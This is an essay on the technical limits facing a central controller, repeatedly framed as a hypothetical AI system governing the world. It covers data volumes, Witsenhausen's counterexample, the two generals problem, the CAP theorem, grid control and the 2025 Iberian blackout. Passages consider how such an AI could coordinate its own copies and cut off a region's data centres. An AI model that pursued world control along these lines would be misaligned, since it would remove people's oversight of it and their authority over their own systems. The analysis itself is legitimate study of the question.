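Two studies from the research firm TeleGeography measure the channels that a world centre could use today. Brodsky (2026), *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, covers the links between countries on the public internet. Mauldin (2025), *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*, also includes private networks, and finds that content and cloud companies such as Google and Meta account for almost three-quarters of all use. A petabit is a million billion bits. The chief executive of the market research company IDC presents its estimate of the data that people and machines generate worldwide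 in Larini (2026), *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| International internet bandwidth, 2026 | 2.3 petabits per second |
| International bandwidth in use, including private networks, 2024 | 6.4 petabits per second |
| Data generated worldwide, 2025 | 55 petabits per second |
| Original part of that data (about a tenth) | 5.5 petabits per second |
| Text that one leading AI model can read at once, 2026 | About 32 megabits |

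The world generates about nine times as much data as its international links were carrying a year earlier. The tenth of that data that is original would fit, but it would need about six-sevenths as much bandwidth as was in use. The gap is not closing quickly. IDC expects the flow of data to grow 2.5-fold between 2025 and 2029, while internet bandwidth has been growing by 23 per cent a year, or about 2.3-fold in four years. These comparisons are rough, because the years differ and a centre in a large country could collect much of the data over domestic lines.

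The same cables have more than enough capacity for stability alone. Suppose each unstable process in the world grew at a rate of 1 per second and sent a two-bit report every second, in a packet with 160 bits of addressing. The international internet could carry reports from about 14 trillion such processes.

At present, reading limits a central controller more than transmission does. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) gives the same figure for Google's model. At about four characters a token, that is 4 megabytes of text. One second of the world's data, if it were all text, would fill the input limit of 1.7 billion copies of such a model. At 10 cents per million tokens, the lowest price Anthropic lists, reading it would cost about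 170 million dollars, more than forty times what the world economy produces in a second. Most of the data is not text, and nobody would want to read all of it, but doing so would take vastly more computing power than exists.

A central controller could not store the data to process later. FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data* reports that less than 2 per cent of the data created or copied in 2020 was kept into 2021.

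### Summaries and exception reports

Human organisations have always dealt with this problem by sending less information. A district can report its total electricity use instead of a million meter readings. The total is enough to decide how many power stations to run, but it does not show that one transformer is about to burn out while another stands idle. An AI system that relied on layers of copies, each condensing what it reads a thousandfold, would need four layers to fit one second of the world's data into a single context window. Almost every detail would be lost on the way up, and each layer would have to guess what the layers above might need.

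Exception reports keep the detail, but only for unusual cases. Chile's Cybersyn project used them to manage factories in the early 1970s. Suppose a million meters each take a 16-bit reading every second. Sending every reading requires 16 megabits per second. If each meter reports only when its reading is more than three standard deviations from its average, about 2,700 meters report in a typical second. Each report needs another 20 bits to identify the meter, but the total still falls to about 0.1 megabits per second, a reduction of more than 99 per cent.

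The saving disappears in an emergency. If a storm pushes every meter out of its normal range at once, the reports need 36 megabits per second because each one carries its own label. That is more than twice the 16 megabits per second needed to send every reading in a fixed order. A channel that was adequate for years may then fail during the storm. Engineers can avoid this by having the meters switch to a fixed order in a crisis, but the channel must still have room for 16 megabits per second.

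Small changes can also add up unnoticed. If a million households each use 100 watts more than usual, but their meters report only changes above 300 watts, the grid needs another 100 megawatts and no household meter reports it. A single meter on the main line would detect the increase, so a central controller should combine exception reports with totals. Each meter should also send an occasional signal that it is working, because the controller otherwise can't tell a broken meter from one with nothing to report.

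Information can also arrive too late for a controller to prevent a problem. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to causes. A centre in a cow's brain triggers heat production only after its blood cools. In a freezing wind, however, nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and it starts to warm itself before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation by error can never be perfect because it begins only after something has gone wrong. Similarly, a report that a factory has missed its target arrives after the damage. A report that its supplier is on strike may arrive in time, but only if someone had already thought to ask about suppliers.

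### What more intelligence changes

Better AI relaxes the limit on processing more directly than it relaxes the others. Faster chips and more efficient models would let a centre read more of the information it already receives, and running more copies of a model would let it read many reports at once.

Better prediction also reduces how much data must be sent. If a meter and the centre run the same forecast, the meter needs to send only the difference between the forecast and the actual reading. A forecast that is ten times more accurate saves about 3.3 bits per reading at the same precision. A more capable system could also choose better summaries and detect when an odd pattern in two districts warranted a closer look at both. But no compression method can, on average, use fewer bits than the unpredictable part of the message contains, unless the centre accepts a less exact copy.

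Making the computer at the end of a cable more intelligent does not increase the cable's capacity. An AI system might design better cables or find the money for more, but someone would still have to make and lay them. Economists have proved comparable minimums for the messages needed to allocate goods, and those also hold however intelligent the planner is. A centre with limited channels can control a few things precisely or many things loosely, and a more intelligent centre can choose between these more wisely.

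Facts that nobody measures are harder still for a controller to obtain. A capable AI system can infer some of them from other data, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. It can also plan where to put new instruments. But if two situations produce exactly the same readings, further analysis of those readings cannot tell them apart. For example, an engineer who notices that a turbine sounds wrong in cold weather has information missing from the power station's records of speed and output. To obtain it, the AI system would need a microphone in the turbine hall, or the engineer would need a reason to report it.

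## Acting together on different information

A centre that cannot read every report has to leave some decisions to others. These decision-makers will see different things, even if they are copies of one AI system and always share its goals. Control theorists call a group with one goal but different information a team, and planning for a team is much harder than planning for a single controller.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

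By the 1960s, engineers had a complete solution to one common kind of control problem. The system is linear, the disturbances follow a bell curve, the cost depends on squared errors and squared effort, and a single controller remembers everything it has seen. The best rule is then linear too, so twice the error calls for twice the correction. It was natural to expect the same of teams. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a very small problem that proved otherwise:

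1. Chance picks a number, x₀, from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ.
2. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds a correction u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The correction costs k²u₁².
3. The second controller sees x₁ blurred by noise with a standard deviation of 1. It subtracts a correction u₂ at no cost, which leaves x₂ = x₁ − u₂.
4. Whatever remains costs x₂².

The two controllers share the goal of minimizing the average total cost. The first has perfect information, but its actions add to the cost. The second has poor information, but it can act without adding to the cost.

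Most researchers study the case where k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing and the second makes its best guess from the blurred reading, the average cost is 0.9615. The best linear rule moves every number about 4 per cent closer to zero and reduces the cost only to 0.96.

Under Witsenhausen's rule, the first controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, regardless of size. These moves have a high cost, but the second controller then only has to distinguish between two values ten units apart, and it almost never confuses them. The total cost falls to 0.404. Using about 4 and −4 instead reduces it to 0.365.

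More levels work better still, because the first controller doesn't have to move each number as far. In *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) used a computer to improve the two rules in turn, without assuming any shape for them. The result was a staircase with four slightly sloping steps on each side of zero.

| First controller's rule | Cost of moving | Cost of remaining error | Total |
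|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Staircase found by Kron and colleagues | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

*A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reached 0.166897, which is less than 0.02 per cent lower. Newer searches have not beaten it. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reached 0.1712, and *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) reached 0.1736 in a search run to check a theorem.

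Lu and Li's theorem is an advance because it establishes exactly where linear rules stop being the best. When σ is 5, a linear rule is best only if *k* is at least about 1.98, ten times the value of *k* in the standard case. They also proved that below that boundary, no formula built from finitely many algebraic operations and exponentials can describe an optimal rule exactly. They expect that numerical approximation may remain the most practical approach there.

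The staircase works because the first controller's move brings the number closer to zero and also lets the second controller work out roughly where the number is. Power stations could do something similar by running only at a few agreed levels of output, which would be easy to distinguish at a distant station even with a poor meter.

If the second controller also knew x₀, the cost would be zero, because the first controller could do nothing and the second could subtract x₀. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows this for a more general version of the problem. The whole cost of 0.167 therefore arises because the second controller does not receive x₀. Using identical copies of an AI system would not avoid this cost, because the two controllers already share a goal and each can work out exactly what rule the other follows.

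Longer chains of controllers are harder to plan. With three controllers in a row, the middle one has to interpret the first one's signal and send a clear signal to the third with a single move. Even after Zhu and Başar restricted the signalling controllers to linear rules, they found a case with three separate solutions, each better than anything close to it. A search that improves its answer in small steps could stop at the wrong one.

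### How hard it is to plan for a team

Suppose two robots are searching a building. At each step, each robot moves left or right and then sees either smoke or clear air. A robot's plan must specify a move for every possible sequence of past sightings. For three steps there are seven such sequences, so each robot has 128 possible plans and the pair has 16,384 combinations. For five steps, the pair has more than four billion billion combinations.

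A single controller that received both robots' sightings would also have many possible plans, but it could simplify the choice by condensing everything seen so far into one set of probabilities about where the fire is, then choosing the best pair of moves for those probabilities. The robots can't do this separately, because their probabilities differ. The right move for one robot after seeing smoke depends on what the other would do after each possible sighting, so the planner has to choose the two plans together.

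In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best plan for two or more agents with different observations is NEXP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can always solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. This limit applies to a superintelligent planner as much as to a human one, and it does not rest on an unproved conjecture, as many claims about hard problems do.

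Free and instant communication removes the extra difficulty. Pynadath and Tambe showed in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) that if agents can freely share everything they see, the team is equivalent to one agent with all the observations. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a great deal of time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief about the state of the world. A central AI system with perfect communications would avoid that jump, but it could still take far too long to find the best plan.

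These theorems concern the best plan for the worst problems of a given size, and do not show that good plans are hard to find for ordinary problems. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) compares simple rules with evenly spaced levels against a cost that no rule can beat. In Witsenhausen's original problem, the cost of the simple rules is never more than eight times that minimum, whatever the values of *k* and σ. When *k* is 0.01 and σ is 500, the best linear rule has a cost of nearly 1, evenly spaced levels have a cost of 0.00089, and no rule can have a cost below 0.00032. Evenly spaced levels therefore reduce the cost more than a thousandfold, even though the exact answer is out of reach.

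Even approximate solutions can be hard to compute. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) shows this for versions with whole numbers and specially chosen noise. If the starting number has *n* possible values, even getting within a factor of almost *n*² of the lowest cost is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. With a thousand possible values, that factor is nearly a million. These cases are contrived, though, and some useful problems are easy. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives algorithms that find the best plan in polynomial time for certain teams working towards a goal, when one agent's actions do not affect what happens to the others or what they see.

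An AI system that wanted to govern the world would need only a plan that worked better than those of its rivals, who face the same mathematical difficulties, rather than the best possible plan. It could also do the hard computing in advance and give each copy a finished rule. The robots, for example, could receive their plans before entering the building.

### When messages travel faster than effects

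Real communication is limited and takes time, so it matters how fast messages need to travel. Michael Rotkowitz, Randy Cogill and Sanjay Lall answered this question in 2005 for linear systems in which each part has its own controller and affects the other parts after some delay. If a message between any two controllers takes no longer than an effect takes to travel between their parts of the system, finding the best rules for the controllers is a convex problem. A convex problem is like a smooth bowl with a single bottom, so a search that always moves downhill will reach the best answer. The result also assumes that relaying a message through a third controller is never faster than sending it directly, which holds automatically if messages take the fastest path.

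Controllers gain nothing by signalling through the system itself when messages travel faster than the effects of their actions. If a power station in Norway changes its output and a message about the change reaches Chile before the effect does, the controller in Chile can allow for it in advance. In Witsenhausen's problem, the effect of the first controller's action reaches the second controller, but no message does.

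*An Algebraic Approach to the Control of Decentralized Systems* (Lessard and Lall, 2013) extends the more general theory behind this condition to other kinds of system, including some with delays. *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011) shows how to find the smallest changes in message delays that would make a network satisfy the condition. An AI system could use that method to decide where to lay faster cables.

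A message takes 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre. The table compares this with some other effects that can cross a continent. The figures are approximate.

| What travels | Time to cover 4,000 km | Does a message get there first? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods on a container ship | 5 days | Easily |
| An infected airline passenger | 4 to 5 hours | Easily |
| A fall in grid frequency | 4 seconds | Yes |
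| Malicious data in the same kind of fibre | 20 milliseconds | At best, they tie |
| A voltage surge on an overhead line | 14 milliseconds | No |

Trade, migration and most of the ordinary economy pass this test by an enormous margin. Whether a disturbance on the electricity grid passes depends on its type. When a power station fails, the fall in frequency spreads fairly slowly because the heavy turbines along the way have to slow down. The surge from a short circuit travels along the wires at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 50% faster than light in optical fibre. A radio signal could almost keep up, but the equipment at each end would add further delay. In a data network, the warning about an attack may use the same cables as the attack, and it starts later because somebody has to detect the attack first.

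Late detection can also make a process hard to control, even when messages travel faster than the process spreads. A message can overtake an infected passenger only if someone knows about the infection, and in early 2020 test results often came too late for that. The theorem also covers only linear systems. Economies and epidemics are not linear, so they could be difficult to control even when messages are fast enough.

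The channel has to be low-noise as well as fast. Grover and colleagues describe a version of Witsenhausen's problem in which the controllers have a separate but noisy channel. As in the original problem, linear rules can be worse than nonlinear ones by an arbitrarily large factor, and the best rules can be hard to find.

### The two generals

Sometimes every member of a team knows enough about the world to act but still has to be sure that the others will too. Computer scientists study this problem with a story about two generals, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. Their armies camp on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, it is destroyed. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

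General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. If it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't risk attacking. B sends a confirmation but can't be sure that it arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and the exchange never ends.

A short proof shows that no exchange of messages would work. Suppose some exchanges did lead to a joint attack, and take the shortest of them. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. The receiver must therefore attack even if the message does not arrive, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. This makes the last message unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the choice of the shortest. The only remaining possibility is an exchange with no messages, which fails because the generals began with no plan to attack. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated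 Attack* (2026) describes this as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each messenger who gets through adds only one more level of "knows that", so no finite number of messengers can create common knowledge. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, when message delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any communication.

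In practice, the generals could accept a small risk and send many messengers with the same order. If chance alone decides which of them the enemy catches, at least one will almost certainly get through. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch showed in the 1990s that the risk remains substantial if the enemy can choose which messages to destroy, even when the generals use a protocol that makes random choices. If the protocol always leads to an attack when both generals want one and every message arrives, then with *r* rounds of messages the enemy can cause only one general to attack with a probability of at least 1/(*r* + 1). Reducing the risk to 1 per cent therefore takes at least 99 rounds.

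### Changing policy together

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. Drivers did not need to exchange messages to switch together, because they had known the date for years and had clocks. The generals could also coordinate if they had agreed on a time before they separated. Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the impossibility result assumes they have no initial plan to attack.

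Copies of an AI system could do the same. Suppose that two copies control the ends of a long power cable between Norway and Chile, and that the cable has to reverse direction at noon on 1 June. Switching only one end could damage the equipment. The programmers put the date and time into both copies before installing them. If each clock is within a millisecond of the correct time, the two ends will switch within two milliseconds of each other, a hundredth of the time a message would take to make the round trip. This works even if the communication link fails on 31 May.

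Now suppose that at one minute to noon, the copy in Norway finds a fault and tries to cancel the reversal. The link loses one message in ten. If Norway sends a single cancellation and doesn't reverse, there is a 10 per cent chance that the message is lost and Chile reverses alone. If Norway instead cancels only after receiving an acknowledgement, there is a 9 per cent chance that Chile cancels but its acknowledgement is lost, so Norway reverses alone. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the first message is lost and both ends reverse despite the fault.

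Adding more acknowledgements barely helps. In a chain of ten messages, where each copy waits for the last message due to it before cancelling, the chance of a split is still about 4 per cent. The chance that both copies cancel falls to 35 per cent, because every message has to arrive. Sending ten identical cancellations at once reduces the risk of a split to one in ten billion, provided that the losses are independent. The losses would not be independent if, say, a ship's anchor cut the cable carrying the messages, since all ten would be lost together.

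The engineers could instead make a split harmless by having both ends switch off at noon and letting each restart in the new direction only while it receives a steady signal from the other. A broken link would then leave the power cable idle, which wastes electricity but damages nothing. This works wherever doing nothing is safe, but it does not help when both action and inaction are dangerous, as with a surgeon halfway through an operation.

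### Crashes and broken links

A larger group of copies could vote on what to do, but they would need to know when the vote was over. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that this can be impossible to guarantee. In their model, every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, and the computers cannot rely on clocks. If even one computer might crash, no protocol without random choices can guarantee that the others will reach a decision.

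The other computers can't tell whether one has crashed or is only slow. If they wait for its vote, they may wait forever, but if they go on without it, the vote may arrive in time to change the result. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that there is always some starting position from which either decision is possible, and that an unlucky sequence of delays can keep the group undecided indefinitely.

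This is a weaker obstacle than the one facing the generals, because the group can always avoid contradictory decisions and risks only a long wait. Practical protocols such as Paxos, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised, act once a majority agrees. Any two majorities share at least one member, so they can't approve different decisions. A group of five can keep working after losing two members. The protocol may stall while messages are badly delayed, but it makes progress once they arrive within a predictable time. If members might lie as well as crash, the group needs to be larger, with at least four members to tolerate one liar.

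A partition forces a harder choice between answering from old information and not answering. Suppose the AI system keeps a register of licensed data centres, with copies in Chile and Norway. The link breaks, the office in Chile revokes a licence, and someone asks the office in Norway whether that licence is valid. The office there can answer from its old copy and be wrong, or it can refuse to answer until the link returns. This is an example of the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved two years later. The theorem states that during a partition no system can guarantee both consistency, in which every answer reflects the latest change, and availability, in which every working computer gives an answer.

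An AI system would not have to make the same choice for every decision. A circuit breaker should open at once, even if its information is out of date, but an application for a new data centre can wait a week. A little preparation can avoid the conflict for some decisions. If the world may have no more than 1,000 licensed data centres, the AI system could give each of ten regions 100 licences to issue. Each region could then issue licences during a partition without the total exceeding the limit, and only a region that had used up its share would have to wait.

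Keeping copies of data consistent adds delay even when every link is working. The computer scientist Daniel Abadi summarized this as PACELC: if there is a partition, a system trades off availability and consistency; else, it trades off latency and consistency. If a site in Norway has to check with one in Chile before answering, every answer takes at least one round trip. If it answers from its own copy, it answers immediately but may be out of date.

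### What one consistent record costs

Google's Spanner database stores copies of each record in several places and gives every change a timestamp, so that anyone who reads the database sees the changes in the order in which they happened. A change takes effect only after a majority of the copies have accepted it, so it has to wait for messages to travel between them.

Spanner also has to allow for errors in its clocks. Google equips its data centres with satellite receivers and atomic clocks, and its software gives the time as a range that is sure to contain the true time. When Google described the system in 2012, the uncertainty was usually between 1 and 7 milliseconds either side of the clock's estimate, and averaged about 4. Before confirming a change, Spanner waits until the timestamp it gave the change has certainly passed everywhere. This takes about twice the uncertainty, or 8 milliseconds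 on average, and some of the wait overlaps with the exchange of messages.

Most of the delay comes from distance and queues. Google's advertising database had copies on both coasts of the United States. An average change took 72 milliseconds if one site handled it and 103 if several did, while an average read took about 9. If the copies were 10,000 kilometres apart, the round trip through fibre would add at least 100 milliseconds to every change. If each change depended on the result of the last, the database could then make no more than ten a second. Changes to unrelated records could happen at the same time, so the database as a whole could handle millions a second.

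A world government could therefore keep a single, up-to-date register of property, money or data-centre licences. Each change would take a fraction of a second, a delay few people would notice.

Spanner is still subject to the CAP theorem. During a partition, the side with a majority of the copies keeps accepting changes and the other side stops. Brewer, by then at Google, reported in 2017 that this rarely mattered. Spanner was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and network problems caused fewer than a tenth of its outages. Google achieves this partly by running its own network with several routes between sites.

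Someone who deliberately cut those routes could stop the AI system from revoking licences in the isolated region. But the AI system could issue licences that expired after a day unless the register renewed them. Cutting the region off would then shut down its data centres within a day, as long as nobody there could make the machines ignore the expiry date.

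## What large networks decide centrally and what they leave local

Google can keep one consistent register for the whole world because its customers can wait a tenth of a second for each change. Electricity grids and data networks also need some decisions faster than that, and a bad decision can cut off millions of people. Their engineers have spent decades choosing which decisions to centralise, so their choices are good evidence of what a centre does well.

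### Layers of control in a power grid

Continental Europe's grid runs from Portugal to Turkey, and engineers keep its alternating current at 50 hertz (cycles per second). When a power station fails and the frequency falls, several kinds of control respond at very different speeds. The times below are typical for Europe.

| What acts | What it responds to | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning turbines and generators | Nothing measured; they slow down | Immediate |
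| Protective relays | Current and voltage at one place | 0.02 to 0.1 seconds |
| Governors in power stations | Frequency at the station | Start within about 2 seconds, finish within 30 |
| One computer per region | Frequency and flows across the region's borders | New orders every few seconds, finish within 5 minutes |
| Control-room staff | The state of the whole region | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Markets and schedulers | Offers, forecasts and planned repairs | 15 minutes to several days ahead |

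The first response, inertia, involves no decision at all. Spinning machinery gives up energy as it slows, and this fills the gap for a few seconds. The frequency falls at a rate of

50 × missing power / (2 × energy stored in the spinning machinery)

Suppose the spinning machinery on a grid stores 500 gigawatt-seconds of energy and the grid loses 2 gigawatts of supply. The frequency falls by 0.1 hertz per second, so it takes ten seconds to drop from 50 hertz to 49, where automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. With half the stored energy, it takes five seconds. Solar panels have no spinning parts, so relying on them leaves less time for every other kind of control, unless their electronics imitate inertia.

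Governors act next. At a common setting, a governor raises its station's output by 4 per cent of capacity when the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz, so a 500-megawatt station adds 20 megawatts. Because the frequency is almost the same across the grid, thousands of stations can share the work without exchanging messages.

Governors stop the fall, but they do not bring the frequency back to 50 hertz, because each adds power only while the frequency is low. Stations cannot easily restore it independently, because if two both aimed for exactly 50 hertz, a tiny difference between their meters would make one keep raising its output while the other kept lowering it. European operators therefore use one computer in each region, usually a country, to restore the frequency.

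The computer takes the region's exports above schedule and subtracts the extra power that its governors should be supplying at the present frequency. Suppose Spain loses 1,000 megawatts. French governors supply an extra 150 megawatts, all of which goes abroad, so the two numbers cancel and the French computer does nothing. Spanish governors supply 50 megawatts and extra imports supply the other 950. The Spanish computer calculates −950 − 50 = −1,000, which is the missing amount, and orders Spanish stations to provide it. Neither computer needs information about what happened in the other country.

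Planning for the next day is much more centralised. A single auction covers most of Europe and settles trades for each quarter of an hour. Grid operators then check that their lines can carry the resulting flows, and order some stations to change their plans. No station could work this out alone, because the best use of each one depends on the costs and locations of all the others. Central planning is feasible here because there are hours to do the calculation.

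### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025. It was the most severe European blackout in more than twenty years and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and the panel presented its conclusions in the *Expert Panel Final Report* in March 2026.

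Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors can absorb it. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Around noon, power flows began to oscillate, and the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that calmed the oscillations but left some lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pushed the voltage down, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected. Generators then began to disconnect.

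| Time | Seconds since first large loss | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Frequency falls, and Iberian generators lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

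Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and drove more generators off the grid. The three large losses came to 2,010 megawatts, about 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts that Spain eventually lost, according to Digital Substation. Automatic equipment cut off customers to halt the fall in frequency, but this could not correct the excess voltage, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that these defences had worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

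Local settings failed. ENTSO-E found that many Spanish wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive and useful power, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. When such a plant quickly cut its output, it also quickly stopped absorbing reactive power. Some conventional generators fell short of their reactive-power requirements, and there was no financial penalty for doing so. Many protective devices had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

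Planning had also left little room for error. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left less margin before generators disconnected. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the president of Aelec, which represents large Spanish electricity companies, blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional spinning generation. Aelec has an interest in blaming the operator, since the panel also faulted conventional power stations. An official Spanish inquiry had already blamed both the power stations and "bad planning" by the operator, according to Carbon Brief. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

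The control centre was also too slow, because staff connected shunt reactors by hand and did not have time to connect them all. According to pv magazine, they also had no live measure of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying. Distance to the equipment did not cause the delay. A signal can cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre and return in 10 milliseconds, so it could have made about 1,900 round trips between the first and second large losses. Automatic switches could have connected the reactors in that time, whether they took orders from Madrid or acted on local readings. It is less certain that this would have stopped the cascade, because so many generators had unsuitable settings.

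Since then, Spain has moved more of the fast response to the power plants. By October 2026, 15 gigawatts of renewable capacity could help to control voltage, 46 per cent of the capacity that could eventually do so (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Restarting the grid has led to calls for more central control. It took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, because operators had to start isolated areas one by one and then synchronise and connect them. Spain's competition regulator wants Red Eléctrica to have more control over the stations that restart the grid, and has warned that nobody has fully tested the process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

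### Routing without a centre

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and nobody directs traffic across all of them. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours choose the routes they prefer and pass them on. If a cable breaks, the networks at each end withdraw the routes that used it, and the others find new paths.

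Letting each network choose its own routes has kept the internet running through many local failures. But networks learn of changes at different times, and until they agree on a route, data can travel in circles or get lost. False routes also spread, so one mistake can have global effects even without central control. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. A larger network passed the announcement on, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

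### Google's central planners

In B4, the private network that joins Google's data centres, a central program tracks demand and spare capacity across the whole network and chooses paths for the traffic. Suppose two data centres each need to send 8 units of data to a third, and their shortest routes share a link that can carry 10. If both use the shortest route, 6 units will not fit, even if a longer route is empty. A central planner can send one data centre's traffic by the longer route. It can also fill links with low-priority copying that can wait if a cable fails. In 2013, Google reported that B4's links were on average about 70 per cent full over long periods, two to three times better than standard practice.

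*Orion* (Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, 2021) is the main published account of how Google controls these networks. Orion is a control plane, the part of a network that configures it rather than carrying its traffic. Google uses it for B4 and the networks inside its data centres. Engineers state the result they want, such as keeping traffic away from a building during repairs, and Orion works out the instructions for each switch.

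In Orion, Google divided the network into domains, each with its own controller, instead of using a single controller for everything. A larger domain allows better routes and smoother changes, but one fault can then do more damage. In the data centres, a second tier of controllers coordinates the domains. Google split this tier into four parts that each control a quarter of the paths, so that losing one part should reduce capacity by at most 25 per cent. The engineers decided against dividing the network further because it would add a great deal of complexity for little extra reliability.

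When a link inside a data centre breaks, the response has three stages:

1. The switches beside the break stop using it within a few milliseconds, without consulting Orion.
2. The controller of that domain tells other switches to avoid the broken link.
3. If the break affects routes between domains, the second tier recalculates the best paths across the whole data centre.

Traffic usually has a working path again within a fraction of a second. Restoring the best set of paths takes 35 to 43 times as long, but little data is lost in the meantime.

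If Orion loses contact with a few switches, it assumes that they have failed and sends traffic around them. If it loses contact with many at once, the fault is probably in the controller or its own communication links, and sending traffic around so many switches would do more harm than good. Orion therefore leaves their last instructions in place, and they keep forwarding data. Google calls this failing static. Ferguson and colleagues report that it happens fairly often and is almost always the right response. They also argue that a central controller is better placed to do this than a single switch, because only the controller can see that many switches have lost contact at the same time.

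Borg, Google's system for deciding which computer runs which program, is similarly centralised. In 2015, Google's engineers reported that a typical Borg cell had about 10,000 machines under one scheduler. Borg ran urgent and less urgent programs on the same machines, and separating them would have required 20 to 30 per cent more machines in a typical cell. A small program on each machine starts and restarts tasks, and keeps them running if the scheduler becomes unavailable. The engineers had not found a limit to how large a cell could grow. They kept cells separate mainly to stop mistakes and failures from spreading.

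Both kinds of system have since grown. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) reports that traffic on Google's global network increased tenfold between 2020 and 2025, and that up to a million AI chips can now work as one logical cluster. In its newest design, Google has merged B4 with its internet-facing network, but control is still divided. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes the merged network's core as physically split into separate parts to isolate faults. Each part has its own control plane.

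### How a central fault spreads

On 12 June 2025, a single faulty update disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's account of the incident. Every request to these services passes through Service Control, a program that checks permissions and usage limits. Google runs a separate copy in each region. Two weeks before the disruption, Google had added new code to Service Control one region at a time. The code had a bug, but it caused no problems during the installation because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.

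On 12 June, someone entered such a change, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and every copy of Service Control began to crash. Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes, had found the cause within 10, and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. But recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because all the copies restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Google's public status page had failed too, so its first notice to customers came about an hour late.

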